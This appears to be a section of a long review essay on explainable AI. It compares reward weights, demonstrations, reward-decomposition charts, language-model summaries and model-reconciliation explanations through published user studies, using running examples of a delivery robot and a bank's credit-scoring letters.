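The two studies used different tests, and each gave an advantage to the form of explanation that did best in it. Sanneman and Shah asked people to describe how the agent decides, to pick its features from a list and weight them, to choose the best of several routes, and to produce a route themselves. Someone who has just read the weights can do the first two tasks by repeating what they read. Lee asked only for routes, which his closed loop had trained people to draw.

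Sanneman and Shah compared weights with HIGHLIGHTS clips, which can miss close decisions, while Lee compared them with lessons that respond to each observer's mistakes. Weights could easily be better than the clips and worse than the lessons.

The tasks may matter even more. In the skateboard task, each action costs 1, and each move with the skateboard earns back 0.825, so riding costs only 0.175 a square. Suppose the goal is five squares away, and the skateboard is four squares from the start and five from the goal:

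walking: 5

fetching the skateboard and riding: 4 + (5 × 0.175) = 4.875

The agent fetches the skateboard, although this takes nine moves instead of five. If the goal were one square nearer to both the start and the skateboard, the total penalty would be 4 for walking and 4.7 for riding, so the agent would walk. An observer who knows both weights exactly can still mispredict the agent's choice, because they have to plan both trips and compare totals that are almost equal. Sanneman and Shah varied the number of features, whereas both of Lee's tasks had three features and differed mainly in how much planning they needed.

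The people who got only weights also had less practice. They went straight from reading the weights to the final tests, while those in the closed loop had already practised on other tests. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of demonstrations from that of practice. A group that received the weights and then practised drawing routes, with corrections but no demonstrations, would help to separate them. Practice in answering doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the fixed series in Lee's earlier study had no tests and still led to lower regret than weights did in both tasks.

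The 68 people in the closed-loop group were probably the same in this study and the previous one, although Lee describes random assignment to all three groups. He gives a single set of closed-loop averages across the two studies, and those averages reproduce the overall results of both. The gap in the skateboard task is probably too large for a shared group to explain, but the likely overlap is another reason not to make much of the small differences in delivery.

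Together, the studies suggest that weights work well for telling people what an agent values but don't prepare them well to predict its behaviour when prediction requires planning. Adding weights to the closed loop did not significantly reduce regret, but people paid more attention, rated each step as more helpful and felt they understood more. It is also easy for an engineer to leave the weights on screen during the lesson.

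### When there are too many weights

A real delivery robot might have separate penalties for mud, gravel, wet grass and a dozen other surfaces. In the 2022 study, abstractions supported understanding better than every other form of explanation except the weights themselves. When there were many features, abstractions were also associated with a lower workload and better ratings.

Grouping several types of terrain under one term discards information. Suppose the robot's penalty is 3 for mud, 2 for wet grass and 1 for gravel, and the engineer groups them as "rough ground", with a penalty of about 2. The robot would take a two-action detour round mud but not round gravel. An observer who knows only the combined figure can't tell these cases apart.

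*An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) notes that people had designed the successful abstractions by hand. It identifies two open problems: generating abstractions automatically, and measuring how much each one reduces understanding in exchange for a lower workload. Until these are solved, the engineer should combine only features whose differences would not change any decision the observer has to predict.

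### Charts that split up the reward

Septon and colleagues tested reward decomposition on 127 people who learned about driving agents and 159 who learned about Pac-Man agents. Some people saw video clips, and others saw still images of the same moments with a chart below each. Participants then compared pairs of goals, such as speeding up and changing lanes, and said which one the agent prioritised or whether it was indifferent. Someone guessing would be right about a third of the time.

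The charts improved people's answers for both kinds of agent, even though people who saw them had no video. But the question suited the charts, which show how much reward the agent expects from each goal. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest it may explain why choosing more important moments added little. Participants didn't have to predict an agent's next action, so the study doesn't show that charts would help with that.

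In Pac-Man, a chart can show what an agent will pursue more clearly than its reward weights can, because the chart adds up everything the agent expects to collect. Eating a normal pill earns 1, a power pill 5, and a ghost at least 20. An agent with exactly those rewards concentrates on normal pills because the maze contains so many of them, but someone who saw only the weights would expect it to hunt ghosts.

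Combining charts with important moments was no better overall than combining them with ordinary ones. Septon and colleagues point to two exceptions, both agents that had closely matched goals. For a driving agent that earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people were right 55% of the time with charts and important moments, and 44% with charts and ordinary ones. For a Pac-Man agent that narrowly preferred ghosts to pills, the figures were 31% and 20%. The difference for the driving agent is well within the margin of error, and for the Pac-Man agent even the group that saw important moments did no better than guessing.

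An earlier experiment found less benefit from charts alone. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, 124 people learned about an agent in a simple strategy game. Some saw reward charts, some saw saliency maps (which highlight the parts of the screen the agent is attending to), some saw both, and a control group saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the control group. Each group had about 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from charts alone.

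### Summaries written by a language model

Charts explain one decision at a time. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses a language model to describe an agent's behaviour as a whole. The program recorded 50 runs of an agent, translated every observation and action into words, and gave the log to GPT-4 Turbo to summarise. The model wrote ten summaries, and the program chose a moderately typical one, because the most typical were too general and the least typical too specific.

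To check the model's summaries, six graduate students in reinforcement learning watched about two minutes of each agent and wrote their own summaries. The model's summaries covered 81% of the students' points, and the students accepted 82% of the model's, with partial matches counting as half in both cases. Some of the points they rejected may have been true, because the model had read 50 runs and the students had seen only a few. But all six rejected the statement that one agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". The agent has no action for checking, and it receives nearby squares as part of its input.

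The researchers then compared the written summaries with HIGHLIGHTS videos in a study of 192 people. The study's three agents had to find a key and unlock a door. One could see everything in front of it, one could see only a small area, and one acted at random. After seeing full runs and both kinds of summary, 75.5% of participants thought the written one was better for understanding the agent.

When people had to match a summary to one of three short videos, they scored similarly with the written summaries and the HIGHLIGHTS videos for all three agents. For the short-sighted agent, people were significantly more confident with the written summary but not significantly more accurate. *SySLLM*'s abstract describes the written summaries as matching or surpassing the videos. The results don't establish either claim, because a study of this size could have missed a moderate difference in either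 direction.

Participants' comments suggest a more serious risk, that people will mistake the language model's guesses for the agent's actual reasons. One participant liked the text because "the summary explains why" the agent turned unexpectedly. Another thought it revealed code the agent was using, such as a rule to turn right at walls. But the language model had seen only a log of the agent's observations, actions and collected reward. It had no access to the neural network that made the decisions, so any reason it gave was a guess. Such guesses are harder to check than claims about behaviour, which people can test by watching the agent.

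### Explaining several agents at once

The warehouse manager may need to understand a team of robots. A video of one robot moving a pallet and then another making a delivery doesn't show whether the pallet had to move first. This is harder to work out when each robot follows its own policy and sees only its surroundings, because the order of their tasks can change from one run to the next.

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, represent each run as a diagram of tasks, with arrows only where one task must precede another. Their summaries show the three most common plans as tables of which robot does what, with a list of ordering rules. In a study of 20 people, participants answered an average of 4.25 of six questions correctly with these summaries and 3.1 with a separate flowchart for each robot. They rated the two forms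 about equally, perhaps because flowcharts are familiar.

A second study, with 21 people, tested written answers to questions about when robots do a task, why they don't do it in certain conditions, and what they do next. The answers distinguished what *must* happen from what *may* happen. People predicted the robots' behaviour much better with these answers than with ones that combined separate explanations of each robot. They also rated these answers higher. But the researchers had adapted the combined answers from a method for single agents, and those answers left out uncertainty. The study is therefore stronger evidence for including information about coordination than for any particular wording.

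But an answer that includes everything uncertain can be of little use to a manager. In a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the robots' timing varied so much that one answer contained 153 conditions that might apply and none that certainly did.

People who work alongside robots also need to agree on a plan with them. Pandya, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration*, reduced each shared strategy to a few landmarks, which are situations that every run of that strategy passes through. In their maze task, one player has to stand on a button to open a door for the other. That moment can be a landmark, whatever paths the players take to reach it. People in pilot studies also asked for text, so the researchers had ChatGPT describe what happened between landmarks. They report that these explanations helped people try more of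 the available strategies and work more efficiently with a new robot partner.

### Matching the form to the job

In these studies, a form usually did well when the test asked for something it displayed or let people practise. The engineer can use the same principle to choose:

| What the observer has to do | Start with | Add if needed |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the robot has the intended priorities | Reward weights, or abstractions if there are many | Charts of a few close decisions |
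| Predict routes on new maps | Demonstrations with tests | Weights kept on screen |
| Make sense of one decision | A stated trade-off | A chart of the main alternatives |
| Get a quick idea of how a robot usually behaves | A short written summary | A clip for each claim |
| Work with a team of robots | Who does what, and which tasks must come first | Tasks whose order may vary |
| Find faults | Demonstrations that include failures | The robot's own reading of the map |

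People might also use an explanation to correct the robot. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) proposes that people will give a robot arm more useful corrections if it names the feature it is unsure about than if it just shows what it has learned. The study measures this by training the robot on each person's corrections and scoring the result. For this purpose, that is a better test than asking people whether they understood the explanation.

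Combining two forms of explanation helps when one supplies what the other leaves out. In Lee's study, a participant who had only the weights asked for "an example puzzle with optimal moves demonstrated". Another, who had only the demonstration of the closed loop, wanted to know what moving into the yellow and purple squares would do. Each was asking for the explanation the other group had received. A participant who had both wrote of one demonstration that they "already knew to avoid the yellow square". That demonstration took time without teaching them anything new, and one showing how far the robot would go to avoid the square would have been more useful.

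The engineer should therefore add a second form only to answer a question that the first leaves open. Written summaries nearly always leave open whether they are true. Admoni and colleagues suggest pairing each pattern in a summary with clips of the agent showing it, which would let people check the text as they read. The engineer should remove any claim they can't find a clip to support.

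## Deciding how much detail an explanation of a prediction should give

A delivery robot makes a series of choices that people can watch, but many AI systems make single predictions, such as the price of an apartment or the chance that someone will repay a loan. A person refused a higher credit limit may see only a score and whatever explanation the bank provides, so the bank has to decide how much detail to include.

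Suppose the bank's model adds up points for income, paying bills on time and the number of open credit accounts. Two accounts earn 5 points, four earn 12 and eight earn 3. Most applicants might not read the full list of points. The bank could shorten it by leaving out income and describing the rest accurately. Or it could mention all three features but replace the points for accounts with a simple rule, "the fewer accounts, the better". That rule is roughly right for someone with eight accounts, but it would mislead someone with two, who would earn more points with four.

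*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes an explanation's soundness, which is how truthfully each part describes the system, from its completeness, which is how much of the system it covers. Leaving out income makes the bank's explanation less complete, and the false rule makes it less sound.

### A music recommender explained in four ways

Kulesza and colleagues tested both kinds of cut on a program that recommended songs. The program found 15 users of the music service Last.fm whose tastes were similar to the participant's, and picked artists they listened to. Then 100 decision trees, each a series of tests on features such as tempo and loudness, voted on which of those artists' songs the participant would like.

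Seventeen people with no background in computer science each listened to up to eight songs, with printed explanations in front of them. After each song, they said why they thought the program had chosen it.

| Group | How the program chose songs | Similar listeners shown | Overview of the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | Sample of the 100 trees | 15 | Yes |
| Medium on both | One simplified tree | 10 | No |
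| Sound but incomplete | Sample of the 100 trees | 5 | No |
| Complete but unsound | A single feature | 15 | Yes |

Three of the four highest scores for people's mental models came from the group given the fullest explanation, while most of the group given the medium one scored near the bottom. The researchers scored each mental model by subtracting incorrect statements from correct ones. They had expected the fullest explanation to overwhelm people and the medium one to work best.

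People with the sound but incomplete explanation also had some of the worst scores, although they trusted what they read. Those with the complete but unsound explanation had the second-highest average score and thought the explanation was well worth the effort. But three of them gave the lowest trust ratings in the study. One couldn't understand why the program kept returning to loudness, and was right to be suspicious, because the program had used many features.

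Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness matters more than soundness, and that designers who must reduce one should reduce soundness. That is a strong conclusion to draw from groups of four or five people. The scoring also put the medium group at a disadvantage, because anyone who said the program followed a single path through a decision tree lost a mark, and that group's explanation showed a single tree. Some of them may have scored badly because they believed it. Misleading people is a real drawback of an unsound explanation, but it doesn't show that a medium amount of detail is hard to understand.

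The viewing figures may not support the researchers' further suggestion that the detailed trees distracted people from the overview. People in the two groups with sound explanations looked at the overview 0.8 times on average, compared with 1.4 times in the unsound group, but one of those two groups never received it. If the average includes that group, the people who did have the overview looked at it about 1.6 times, which is more often than the unsound group did.

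Their advice is riskier for a bank than for a music service. A listener loses nothing by being wrong about loudness, but an applicant with two accounts who closes one in the belief that fewer is better may end up with a lower score.

### A full explanation that hid a mistake

People described the system best when they were given the fullest explanation. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues found in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) that a full explanation can make people worse at noticing the system's mistakes.

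Their participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York with help from a model that added up weighted features. Everyone saw the same eight features of each apartment and the same predicted prices. Some people learned that the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others that it used all eight features. Half of each group could see the weights. These weights were a fully sound and complete explanation, because the model only added up the weighted features.

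The two-feature model valued each bathroom at $350,000 and each square foot at $1,000. This worked well for ordinary apartments, but the researchers invented one with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, nearly as much as for the entire floor area.

In the first two experiments, people who saw the two weights guessed the model's predictions most accurately. On ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model did, although following them would have made their estimates more accurate. People who could see the weights, whether two or eight, corrected the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment less than people who couldn't.

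| Experiment | People | What was different | Did visible weights make people correct the model less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates first | No detectable difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning; no detectable difference with it |

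Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and replicated the main result, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. However, the result seems to depend on the model making a glaring error. In the first two experiments, they found no significant difference in how far people departed from the model's price for an apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

The researchers attribute this to information overload. That is plausible for people who saw all eight weights, since they did worst at predicting the model and at estimating the prices of ordinary apartments. It is less convincing for the fourth experiment, which used only the two-feature model, because two weights are not much to read. Perhaps seeing how the price adds up makes it look justified, or keeps people's attention on the sum instead of the apartment. Either would explain why the warning helped.

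People who couldn't see the weights also benefited from a misunderstanding. They seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed that it would predict a lower price than it did. Their own estimates may have stayed close to that guess, which was more sensible than the model's prediction. This can't be the whole explanation, because the difference remained in the fourth experiment, which didn't ask people to guess the model's prediction.

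The bank's applicants and loan officers may therefore need different things. An applicant who wants to predict their score benefits from seeing a few weights. An officer who checks scores for mistakes would do better to make their own judgement first and to get a warning about unusual applications. A warning works only if someone can tell which applications are unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to do this, but in their experiment they wrote the warnings themselves and already knew what was wrong.

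### Which details slow people down

Two explanations of equal length can take very different amounts of effort to understand. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (also published as *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*), Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how much time different kinds of complexity add. Their explanations were sets of if-then rules for recommending meals or medicines to imaginary aliens, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to work out a recommendation, check one, or say whether a change in the alien's circumstances would make a difference.

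The researchers recruited 900 people but analysed only 367, mainly because the others failed the practice questions. These are the average delays for people who answered correctly:

| Added to the rules | Extra time per question |
|---|---|
| One more line | About 1 second |
| One more item in each rule's recommendation | About 2 seconds |
| One more repetition of a condition | 1 to 2 seconds, not statistically significant |
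| One more new concept | About 6 seconds |

A new concept here is a combination of conditions that the rules use more than once. The bank might define "steady" as paying at least 95% of bills on time and having fewer than five accounts, then use the word in several rules. People answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the whole combination each time, although we would expect the defined word to save effort. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) had earlier found the same.

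This seems to conflict with Sanneman and Shah's finding that abstractions lowered people's workload when a reward function had many features. One difference is that Lage and colleagues' participants had little chance to get used to a concept, because it appeared only twice in a set of rules and every question was about a different alien. The word "steady" may well save time for a loan officer who uses it all day, but probably not for an applicant who reads one letter.

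None of these kinds of complexity significantly affected accuracy. But Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed and had removed those who couldn't do the practice questions, whereas an applicant who doesn't want to spend another 20 seconds on a letter can stop reading.

A short explanation can also fail because of a single unclear word. In *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025), Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a bank that rejects a loan because the applicant's "income" and "character" were too low. Most people know what income is, but they can't tell what the bank means by "character".

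Rossberg and colleagues therefore developed two questionnaires, one with eight items for numerical features and one with nine for categorical features. The items assess whether people understand what a feature means, how someone would measure it, and why it would help to predict the outcome. The researchers refined the items with experts, members of the public and a pilot study, then checked the questionnaires' structure with 1,440 participants. They suggest giving the questionnaires, before the model is built, to the people who will receive its explanations, so that its designers can favour features those people understand.

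The scale measures how well people think they understand a feature, which may differ from how well they actually understand it. Self-ratings were a poor guide to understanding in Hase and Bansal's study and in Lee's. A model can also use a familiar feature in unexpected ways. The apartment model's worst mistakes came from its bathroom weight, and the eight-feature version lowered the price for each extra room to compensate for counting bedrooms separately. People might rate "total rooms" as easy to understand and still be puzzled by that negative weight. The scale is most useful for rejecting features like "character", and the bank would still need to test the finished explanation.

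### Conclusions that an explanation can't support

An accurate, readable explanation can still mislead people about what it leaves out. In Kulesza and colleagues' study, every participant at some point assumed the program had information it didn't, such as the tone of the singer's voice, although they all had a complete list of the features it used. One person read the list several times and still asked whether the program had access to the lyrics.

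Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, studied this problem with a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. They used common explanations of single predictions, including these two:

- A contribution chart shows how much each feature raised or lowered this applicant's score.
- A what-if curve shows how the score would change if one feature changed and the others stayed the same. (Researchers call this individual conditional expectation.)

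The contribution chart and the curves can't replace each other. Suppose the average applicant to the bank described earlier gets 8 points for their accounts. Someone with eight accounts gets 3, so the contribution chart shows −5. From the chart alone, they might assume that they have too few accounts and open more, when closing four would gain them 9 points. Suppose also that the curve for paying on time is the steepest. From the curves alone, the applicant might conclude that late payments explain their low score. But if they pay on time exactly as often as the average applicant, that feature contributed nothing to the difference between their score and the average.

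Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people with no formal training in machine learning and found both mistakes. Four took the sign of a feature's contribution as a guide to which way to change the feature, and all nine used the curves to judge which features had mattered most. The researchers call such explanations "leaky" because people can use them correctly only if they know details the explanations hide.

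Giving the interviewees more information didn't reliably help. When they saw three kinds of explanation side by side, which together answered every question, they tended to stay with their favourite and treat any agreement from the others as confirmation. A chatbot that answered each question with the right explanation also often failed to correct the original mistake, because it never told them they had made one.

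The researchers therefore built a chatbot, Explanation Navigator, that checks whether the explanation on screen can answer a person's question. If it can't, the chatbot explains why and shows an explanation that can. They tested it on 316 people, each of whom saw either contribution charts or what-if curves. A third got only the explanation and a short note about what it showed. Another third used a chatbot that pointed out the explanation's limits but didn't offer an alternative, and the rest used the full version. The chatbot users had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants.

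Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. For six of the questions, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". This table shows how often people recognised that:

| | Short note only | Limits pointed out | Full chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution charts | 29% | 50% | 66% |
| What-if curves | 16% | 34% | 61% |

People who used the full chatbot learned something about what the explanations mean, though it might also have made them more suspicious. More than three-quarters of their questions went beyond the explanation, so they had often heard that it couldn't answer. Someone who always chose "cannot tell" would get all six of these questions right but the other four wrong. People who used the full chatbot also did better on those four, by about 13 percentage points with either kind of explanation. With contribution charts, they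 got 80% right, compared with 68% for those who had only the note.

It is less clear which part of the chatbot caused the gain. People who used it spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for those who had only the note, so some of the gain may come from practice. No group used a chatbot that gave the right explanation without pointing out the mistake, so the only evidence that this wouldn't be enough comes from the nine interviews. People also took the test straight after the lesson, and even those who used the full chatbot were wrong on more than a third of the questions that had no answer.

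### Is less better?

Removing some detail clearly helps. People predicted the apartment model's outputs better when they saw two weights rather than eight, and Lage and colleagues' participants worked faster when explanations introduced fewer new concepts. They also cite a 2015 study by Bussone and colleagues, in which very detailed explanations from a medical system made clinicians trust it more but also rely on it too much. Shorter explanations prevented the over-reliance but reduced trust somewhat.

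An explanation that is easier to read doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, 22 clinicians diagnosed lung diseases with help from an AI system. The format of its explanations affected how long they took, how much effort they reported and how much they trusted the system, but had no detectable effect on their diagnoses. A study this small could have missed one. Giving people more time to read a complicated explanation may not help either. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* reports a hiring task in which some people found heatmap explanations overwhelming. When the researchers repeated the task with 143 students and no time limit, the explanations still made no difference to performance.

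When an explanation leaves out detail, people may not notice what is missing. In the music study, people distrusted the explanation that named a single feature, perhaps because they could hear that it didn't fit the songs. People given the sound but incomplete explanation trusted it more, despite their poor mental models. Xuan and colleagues' participants filled the gaps with their own assumptions. People whose chatbot pointed out the limits of the contribution charts without offering anything else rated the charts as less detailed than people who had only the note did, although both groups saw the same charts.

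One compromise is to start with a summary and let people ask for more detail. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* tested this with explanations of a model's training data. People who could open the details step by step took in much more than those who got only a summary, but reported about the same mental effort. People who saw all the details at once didn't consistently criticise the data any better than those with summaries. This is good evidence that the order and pace of details matter as well as the amount.

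But this has the same weakness as letting observers request their own demonstrations. An applicant who has concluded from the contribution chart that they should open more accounts has no reason to look further. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's weights until someone asks for them, which might keep people's attention on the apartment, but they haven't tested this. Someone who asks for the weights could still overlook the third bathroom as easily as the people who saw them from the start.

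The bank should therefore leave out only the details that an applicant can safely do without, and provide them on request. In the letter, it can list the features that affected the score most and offer the full points table. Even if the applicant doesn't ask, it should explain that a negative contribution doesn't show which way to change a feature, and give the change that would help. Before sending any letters, the bank can use Xuan and colleagues' test by asking a few people questions that they can't answer from the letter, with "cannot tell" as one of the options. If most of them choose another answer, the bank should add a sentence to the letter, even if everyone found it clear.

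## Changing surprising behaviour or explaining it

A designer can explain an agent's surprising behaviour or change it. Suppose the delivery robot has to get past a lawn that is muddy under the grass. Crossing takes four actions with a total cost of 7, while going round takes six actions with a total cost of 6, so the robot goes round. Passers-by see dry-looking grass and expect it to cross. The designer could make it cross anyway, which adds 1 to the cost of every trip, or have it tell people about the mud. The designer could also put a low fence round the lawn, so that nobody would expect the robot to cross. The fence makes more sense if the robot passes every day than if it passes once.

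### Moving as expected and moving clearly

Acting as people expect is difficult because their expectations depend on whether they know the agent's goal. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish two properties that engineers had often treated as one. Predictable motion matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, while legible motion lets an observer infer the goal quickly and confidently while the motion is under way. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare the difference to that between scribbling in a diary out of habit and writing carefully in a note that someone else has to read.

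Their main example is a robot hand reaching for one of two objects that stand close together. Someone who knows the hand is reaching for the object on the right expects it to go straight there, but the start of a straight reach is ambiguous to someone who doesn't know. If the hand first swings out to the right, its goal becomes clear early, but the movement looks odd to anyone who already knew the goal.

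The researchers model the observer's guess with Bayes' rule, assuming that people expect efficient movement:

P(goal | motion so far) ∝ P(motion so far | goal) × P(goal)

A simplified version shows the conflict. Put the two objects 40 cm ahead of the hand and 10 cm apart, and suppose that each extra centimetre makes a path about 2.7 times less likely. Because both objects are equally far from the start, only the distances still to go matter:

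| Reach for the right-hand object | Distance left to it at halfway | Distance left to the other object | Observer's confidence in the right goal | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 20.2 cm | 21.4 cm | 77% | 40.3 cm |
| Swinging out 10 cm | 20.6 cm | 25.0 cm | 99% | 43.0 cm |

The swing makes the goal nearly certain by halfway, but it adds 2.7 cm that an observer who knows the goal would not expect. With only one object, a straight reach would be both predictable and legible.

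Dragan and Srinivasa tested this on 432 people with slowed-down videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, and a person. Some participants knew the goal, drew the path they expected, and rated from 1 to 7 how well the video matched it. They rated the straight reach 0.8 points higher on average than the swinging one. The others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, and scored higher for early, correct answers. They averaged 6.75 for the swinging reach and 5.73 for the straight one, while random guessing would have scored about 2.5. The conflict therefore appears in people's judgements as well as in the equations, but the choice of path explained only about 2% of the variation in either measure.

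HERB was the exception, because people found its straight reach no more expected than its swinging one. When the researchers asked five more people how HERB would reach, each imagined a different path. One thought its large hand would knock over the other object, and another thought the robot would move one joint at a time. So a designer who wants a robot to act as expected has to find out what people expect of that particular robot.

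Exaggeration also has a limit. In a further study of 297 people, a moderate swing by the dot made its goal clearer, but larger swings did not make it any clearer. Another 90 people, who saw only the first half of a path, were less confident about the goal after the largest swing than after a moderate one, and more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither object. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore restrict how far a legible path may stray from the expected one.

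The right choice depends on who is watching. A co-worker who sent the robot to fetch the right-hand cup doesn't need a hint about its goal, but one who is about to reach for a cup too would benefit from an early hint. Dragan (2015) found in *Legible Robot Motion Planning* that predictable and legible motion improved performance and people's trust and comfort in a physical task that people and a robot did together.

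### Finding the fewest corrections

Over a whole task, an observer may mistake the robot's goal, have an old map or misunderstand what the robot can do. Researchers call a plan explicable if the robot can carry it out and it looks close to the best plan to the observer. Passers-by would find it explicable for the robot to cross the muddy lawn, but not to go round it. But an explicable plan can take the robot a great deal of time or effort, and sometimes there isn't one.

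Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, propose correcting the observer instead. The robot has its own model of the task, which lists the starting situation, the goal, and what each action costs, requires and changes. It also has an estimate of the observer's model. A program searches for the fewest corrections to the observer's model after which

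cost of the robot's plan = cost of the cheapest plan,

with both costs calculated in the corrected model. This makes the explanation contrastive, because the plan has to match or beat every alternative the observer could think of.

Their example is Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, which has to carry a block to another place. Fetch may topple unless it tucks in its arm and lowers its torso before moving. Its plan is to pick up the block, tuck, move and put the block down. A human operator doesn't know three things: that moving requires a tucked arm, that moving requires a lowered torso, and that tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The operator therefore thinks tucking is a waste of time. This is how different corrections would change that view:

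| What the operator learns | Cheapest plan, in the operator's view | Does Fetch's plan look best? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pick up, move, put down | No, tucking looks unnecessary |
| Moving requires a tucked arm | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | Yes |
| Moving requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso | Pick up, tuck, crouch, move, put down | No, a step seems to be missing |
| Moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking lowers it | Pick up, tuck or crouch, move, put down | Yes, equally good |
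| Moving requires a tucked arm, and tucking lowers the torso | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | Yes |
| All three facts | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | Yes |

The smallest sufficient explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. But if the operator later learns that the torso must be low too, Fetch's plan will look wrong again, because the operator still doesn't know that tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

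Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a second kind of explanation, the shortest one that none of the remaining differences between the models can overturn. For Fetch, they give the pair of facts about the torso. The table shows that another pair, the fact about the tucked arm and the fact that tucking lowers the torso, could not be overturned either. This pair would be the better choice, because the researchers' pair leaves the operator thinking that crouching would work instead of tucking, but their definition treats the two pairs as equal. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value such theoretically equivalent explanations differently.

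Lasting explanations take longer to find. In simulated planning problems for a rover, the program took under two minutes to find the smallest explanation and between about 34 and 63 minutes to find a lasting one. Both kinds contained one or two of the ten differences between the models. In a set of delivery problems, both kinds included at least four of the five differences, so the search spared the observer at most one.

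The method also assumes that the robot knows the observer's model and that the observer can plan as well as the robot can. The second assumption is doubtful, because Lee's participants were right on fewer than half of the hard maps even with only three reward features. An observer given the right correction may still not see why it makes the plan best.

### What people did with the corrections

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up to an earlier paper with the same title, tried the method in a mock search-and-rescue task. After a disaster, rubble has blocked some paths in a building and other paths have opened, so the robot inside has a better map than the commander outside.

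In the first of two experiments, 22 people played the robot and each explained 12 plans by marking corrections on the commander's map. Twelve participants only had to show that each plan worked and was the best available, and they mostly marked every difference between the two maps. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations used the smallest sufficient set of corrections. Participants were more convinced that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Some added written reasons, such as the cost of a particular alternative, which suggests that a list of facts leaves out part of what people want to say.

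In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's plans were the best available. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for most wrong ones, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. People who asked for explanations usually judged the plans correctly. But nobody judged the same plans without the option of asking for explanations, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations helped.

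People asked for explanations much less often when the robot did what they expected, but they still asked about a third of the time. The researchers attributed this to caution and to the effort of checking a route, since people don't find the best path as reliably as a program does.

### Trading odd behaviour against explanation

A robot doesn't have to choose between acting exactly as expected and explaining everything. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, combine the two in one objective. Their program looks for the plan and explanation that together minimise

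number of corrections + α × (cost of the plan − cost of the robot's cheapest plan),

provided that the plan looks best to the observer after the corrections. The weight α sets how many corrections it is worth making to save one unit of cost.

The averages from the search-and-rescue study show how the weight works. They come from different sets of maps, but suppose they were three options for a single trip:

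| Plan | Corrections | Plan cost | Total if α = 0.1 | Total if α = 0.3 | Total if α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's cheapest | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | **2.5** |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 | 1.3 | **1.9** | 4.0 |
| What the commander expects | 0 | 16 | **1.05** | 3.15 | 10.5 |

When α is 0.1, the lowest total is 1.05, so the robot does what the commander expects. When α is 0.3, the lowest total is 1.9 and the robot compromises. When α is 1, the lowest total is 2.5 and the robot takes its most efficient route. A rover on Mars would use a low α because it can send very little data. The same method could help after a software update, when a robot could reveal its new manoeuvres a few at a time and otherwise behave as it used to.

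The objective accounts for the burden of explaining on the robot, but not for the observer's effort to check a plan or understand a correction. Observers also differ. The commanders seemed to fall into two groups, one much more likely to ask for explanations than the other, so a single weight would suit few of them.

### Changing the surroundings

*Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) describes a restaurant where a robot carries food from the kitchen to two booths. Customers expect it to pass between two tables, but it can't fit and has to go round. Explaining this to every customer would be tiresome. Putting two barriers across the gap would lead customers to expect the longer route.

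Their program weighs the price of such changes against the customers' surprise and the length of the robot's route. It chose no barriers when the robot served a customer once, and two barriers when it served each customer up to ten times. A rough reconstruction shows why. The researchers' measure of surprise grows exponentially with the number of unexpected extra moves, so four extra moves would score e⁴, or about 55. At 30 each, two barriers cost 60, slightly more than one surprise. The researchers also assume that surprise fades by 10% with each serving, so ten servings add up to

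55 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹) ≈ 356,

which is far more than the barriers cost.

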